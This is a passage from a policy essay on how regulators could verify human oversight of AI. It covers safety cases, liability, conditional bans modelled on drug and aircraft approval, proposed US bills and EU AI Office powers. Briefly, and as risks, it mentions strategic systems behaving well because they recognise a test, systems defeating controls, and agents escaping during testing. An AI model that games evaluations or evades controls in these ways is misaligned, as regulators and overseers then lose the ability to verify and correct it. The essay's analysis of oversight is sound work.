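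The agency might have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff, and the result may be of little use in judging oversight at a hospital or a bank. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when the answers are unclear. That seems sensible, but the checklist answers may be clear and still wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, though clinicians with their qualifications would have passed most checklists.

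Even with experiments, researchers may disagree about which rankings the overseer should have corrected, because a hiring tool cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its choice was the best available.

Better records would help with real cases. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, participants point out that many organisations can show that a clinician overrode a recommendation, but few can show what the clinician saw or whether the clinician could still intervene. One participant expects AI monitors to collect this evidence. Another replies that a monitor can confirm that a step took place, but cannot supply the clinician's reasons if nobody recorded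 them.

### A regulator weaker than the system

Anyone who plants errors to test human overseers must know the right answers. For benefit claims, a panel of experienced officials can provide them. If a system understands dams better than any engineer, the regulator can still plant errors in its report that people understand, such as two gates sharing a generator, but not the more worrying errors that nobody would think of.

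The regulator could use a second AI system to check the first, but it would then need a reason to trust the second, and testing that system would raise the same difficulty. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues more generally that a regulator can verify an overseer's ability no better than a customer can, and so has to rely on procedure. A superhuman system would be more capable than the regulator, the customer and the overseer.

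One way to limit this regress is to require the developer to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. With a safety case, the regulator only has to look for flaws in the argument, which is usually easier than constructing it.

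*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The developer of a highly capable system could rarely use the argument from inability. Relying on AI advisers restarts the regress, because someone must then establish that the advisers are credible. The argument from controls looks the most useful, because a regulator can have skilled attackers try to defeat the controls, though a superhuman system might find a way that the attackers missed. Like a debate, a long safety case can also contain an error that neither side can find.

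Regulators can avoid part of the problem by checking facts that don't require them to understand the model. Nannini and colleagues discuss enforcing an agent's permissions outside the model, and an inspector can check whether a benefits agent has a password for the payment system. A regulator can also use a computer to check a formal proof. But such checks cover narrow properties, and an inspector who confirms that the agent has no password still doesn't know whether its assessments are right.

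A regulator can also spread the work of evaluating the system among independent bodies, such as universities, rival companies and public institutes, and reward them for finding faults. These bodies do not have to be stronger than the system, but each has to find faults the others missed. The approach fails if they all miss the same faults, which will probably happen if they build their tools on the same underlying model.

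*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, considers replacing verification with liability. A provider promises to pay its customer if the human fallback fails. To compensate the customer fully on average, the promised sum must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If the loss is €10,000 and customers can prove half of all failures, the sum is €20,000. If they can prove one in ten, it is €100,000, which the provider may be unable to pay and a court may refuse to enforce because it considers the sum a penalty. Where expertise is superhuman, the chance of proof could be close to zero, and the required sum would be more than any provider could pay.

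A regulator can sometimes break the regress by checking outcomes. It can compare a system's predictions of patients' recovery with what actually happened, even if it understands neither the system nor the medicine. This doesn't work well for a strategic system, which may have behaved well in the test because it recognised the test.

### Forbidding use until a method works

A legal mandate could secure decent oversight of a system that is superhuman only in speed or volume, because more people and time can make up the difference. A benefits agency, for example, can hire more reviewers and delay its letters to give them time to check decisions. Hiring more people cannot make up for superhuman expertise or strategy. Overseeing a system with those abilities requires a reliable technique, which a law cannot create by ordering companies to have one, and the success rates that researchers have calculated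 for oversight across wide gaps in ability are far too low to rely on.

A legislature can forbid a use of AI until somebody shows that a method of overseeing it works. The developer earns nothing from that use while the ban lasts, so it has a reason to pay for research into oversight.

Medicines are the best-known precedent. Since 1962, American law has required manufacturers to show in well-controlled studies that a drug works before they sell it. The regulator does not need to know how the drug works, because it can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A regulator could approve a system with superhuman medical expertise on similar evidence. But trials are poor at finding rare disasters. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 per cent chance of including no deaths from it. A strategic AI system, unlike a drug, might also behave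 differently because it is in a trial.

Aviation authorities must certify each type of aircraft before airlines can use it to carry passengers, and they can ground it later. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had an incomplete picture of the flight-control software involved in both crashes. Its legal authority to refuse a certificate was of limited use because it depended on Boeing to explain the aircraft.

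A conditional ban can also lead to deaths. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 1,000 people a year, but might have a hidden fault that would kill 50,000 before anyone noticed. Counting only expected deaths, a year's delay for research is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the fault by more than two percentage points. If the chance started at 1 per cent, no research could justify the delay. If it started at 20 per cent and the research would halve it, the delay would save an expected net 4,000 lives. For strategic systems, people's estimates of these probabilities differ by far more than this, which explains much of their disagreement about bans.

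The standard of proof matters as much as the ban. The ban is permanent if no developer could ever meet the standard, and does very little if a checklist is enough. Demanding evidence favours large companies that can afford to produce it. Developers may also keep using the system internally or move the work to a country without the rule.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time, but it would end even if they had not found a way to oversee the model. The power to block training is closer to a conditional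 ban, provided the law states what a company must show to have the block lifted.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Evaluators inside a company could see models before release, which would avoid much of the European argument about internal testing, but they would still face the regress. Another bill in Congress, the MONITOR Act, is closer to medicines law because it would require approval before an advanced model is released. None of these bills has become law.

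Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures come after release, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin whom Soares interviewed, notes that a provider can say it has shut one model down and is using another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problems. Such a restriction is much less burdensome than a ban on the whole model, and an inspector can check compliance without understanding the model.

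### Institutions as overseers

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that monitoring will be enough for highly capable agents. People who delegate work to other people usually control them with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and act too fast and at too large a scale for any supervisor to follow. Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible to outsiders and settle who is liable for them.

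*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would tie each agent to a person or company accountable for it. Software would check the agent's authority under the applicable legal rules each time it acted, and revoking that authority would serve as a legal stop button. Platforms and companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. This would help most with speed, since the check would run as fast as the agent. But people would still have to write the rules, and an agent that escaped during a test would be unlikely to be registered.

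The case for institutional oversight is that an institution, unlike a person at a screen, can compare millions of decisions, employ specialists who spend months on one system, protect staff who report bad news, and refuse profitable uses. Courts can also act, even where it is unclear whether the AI Act applies. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

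Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them. More resources would enable the office to examine a developer's evidence closely and keep a system out of use where that evidence falls short, though its staff still could not judge the work of a system that no expert understands.
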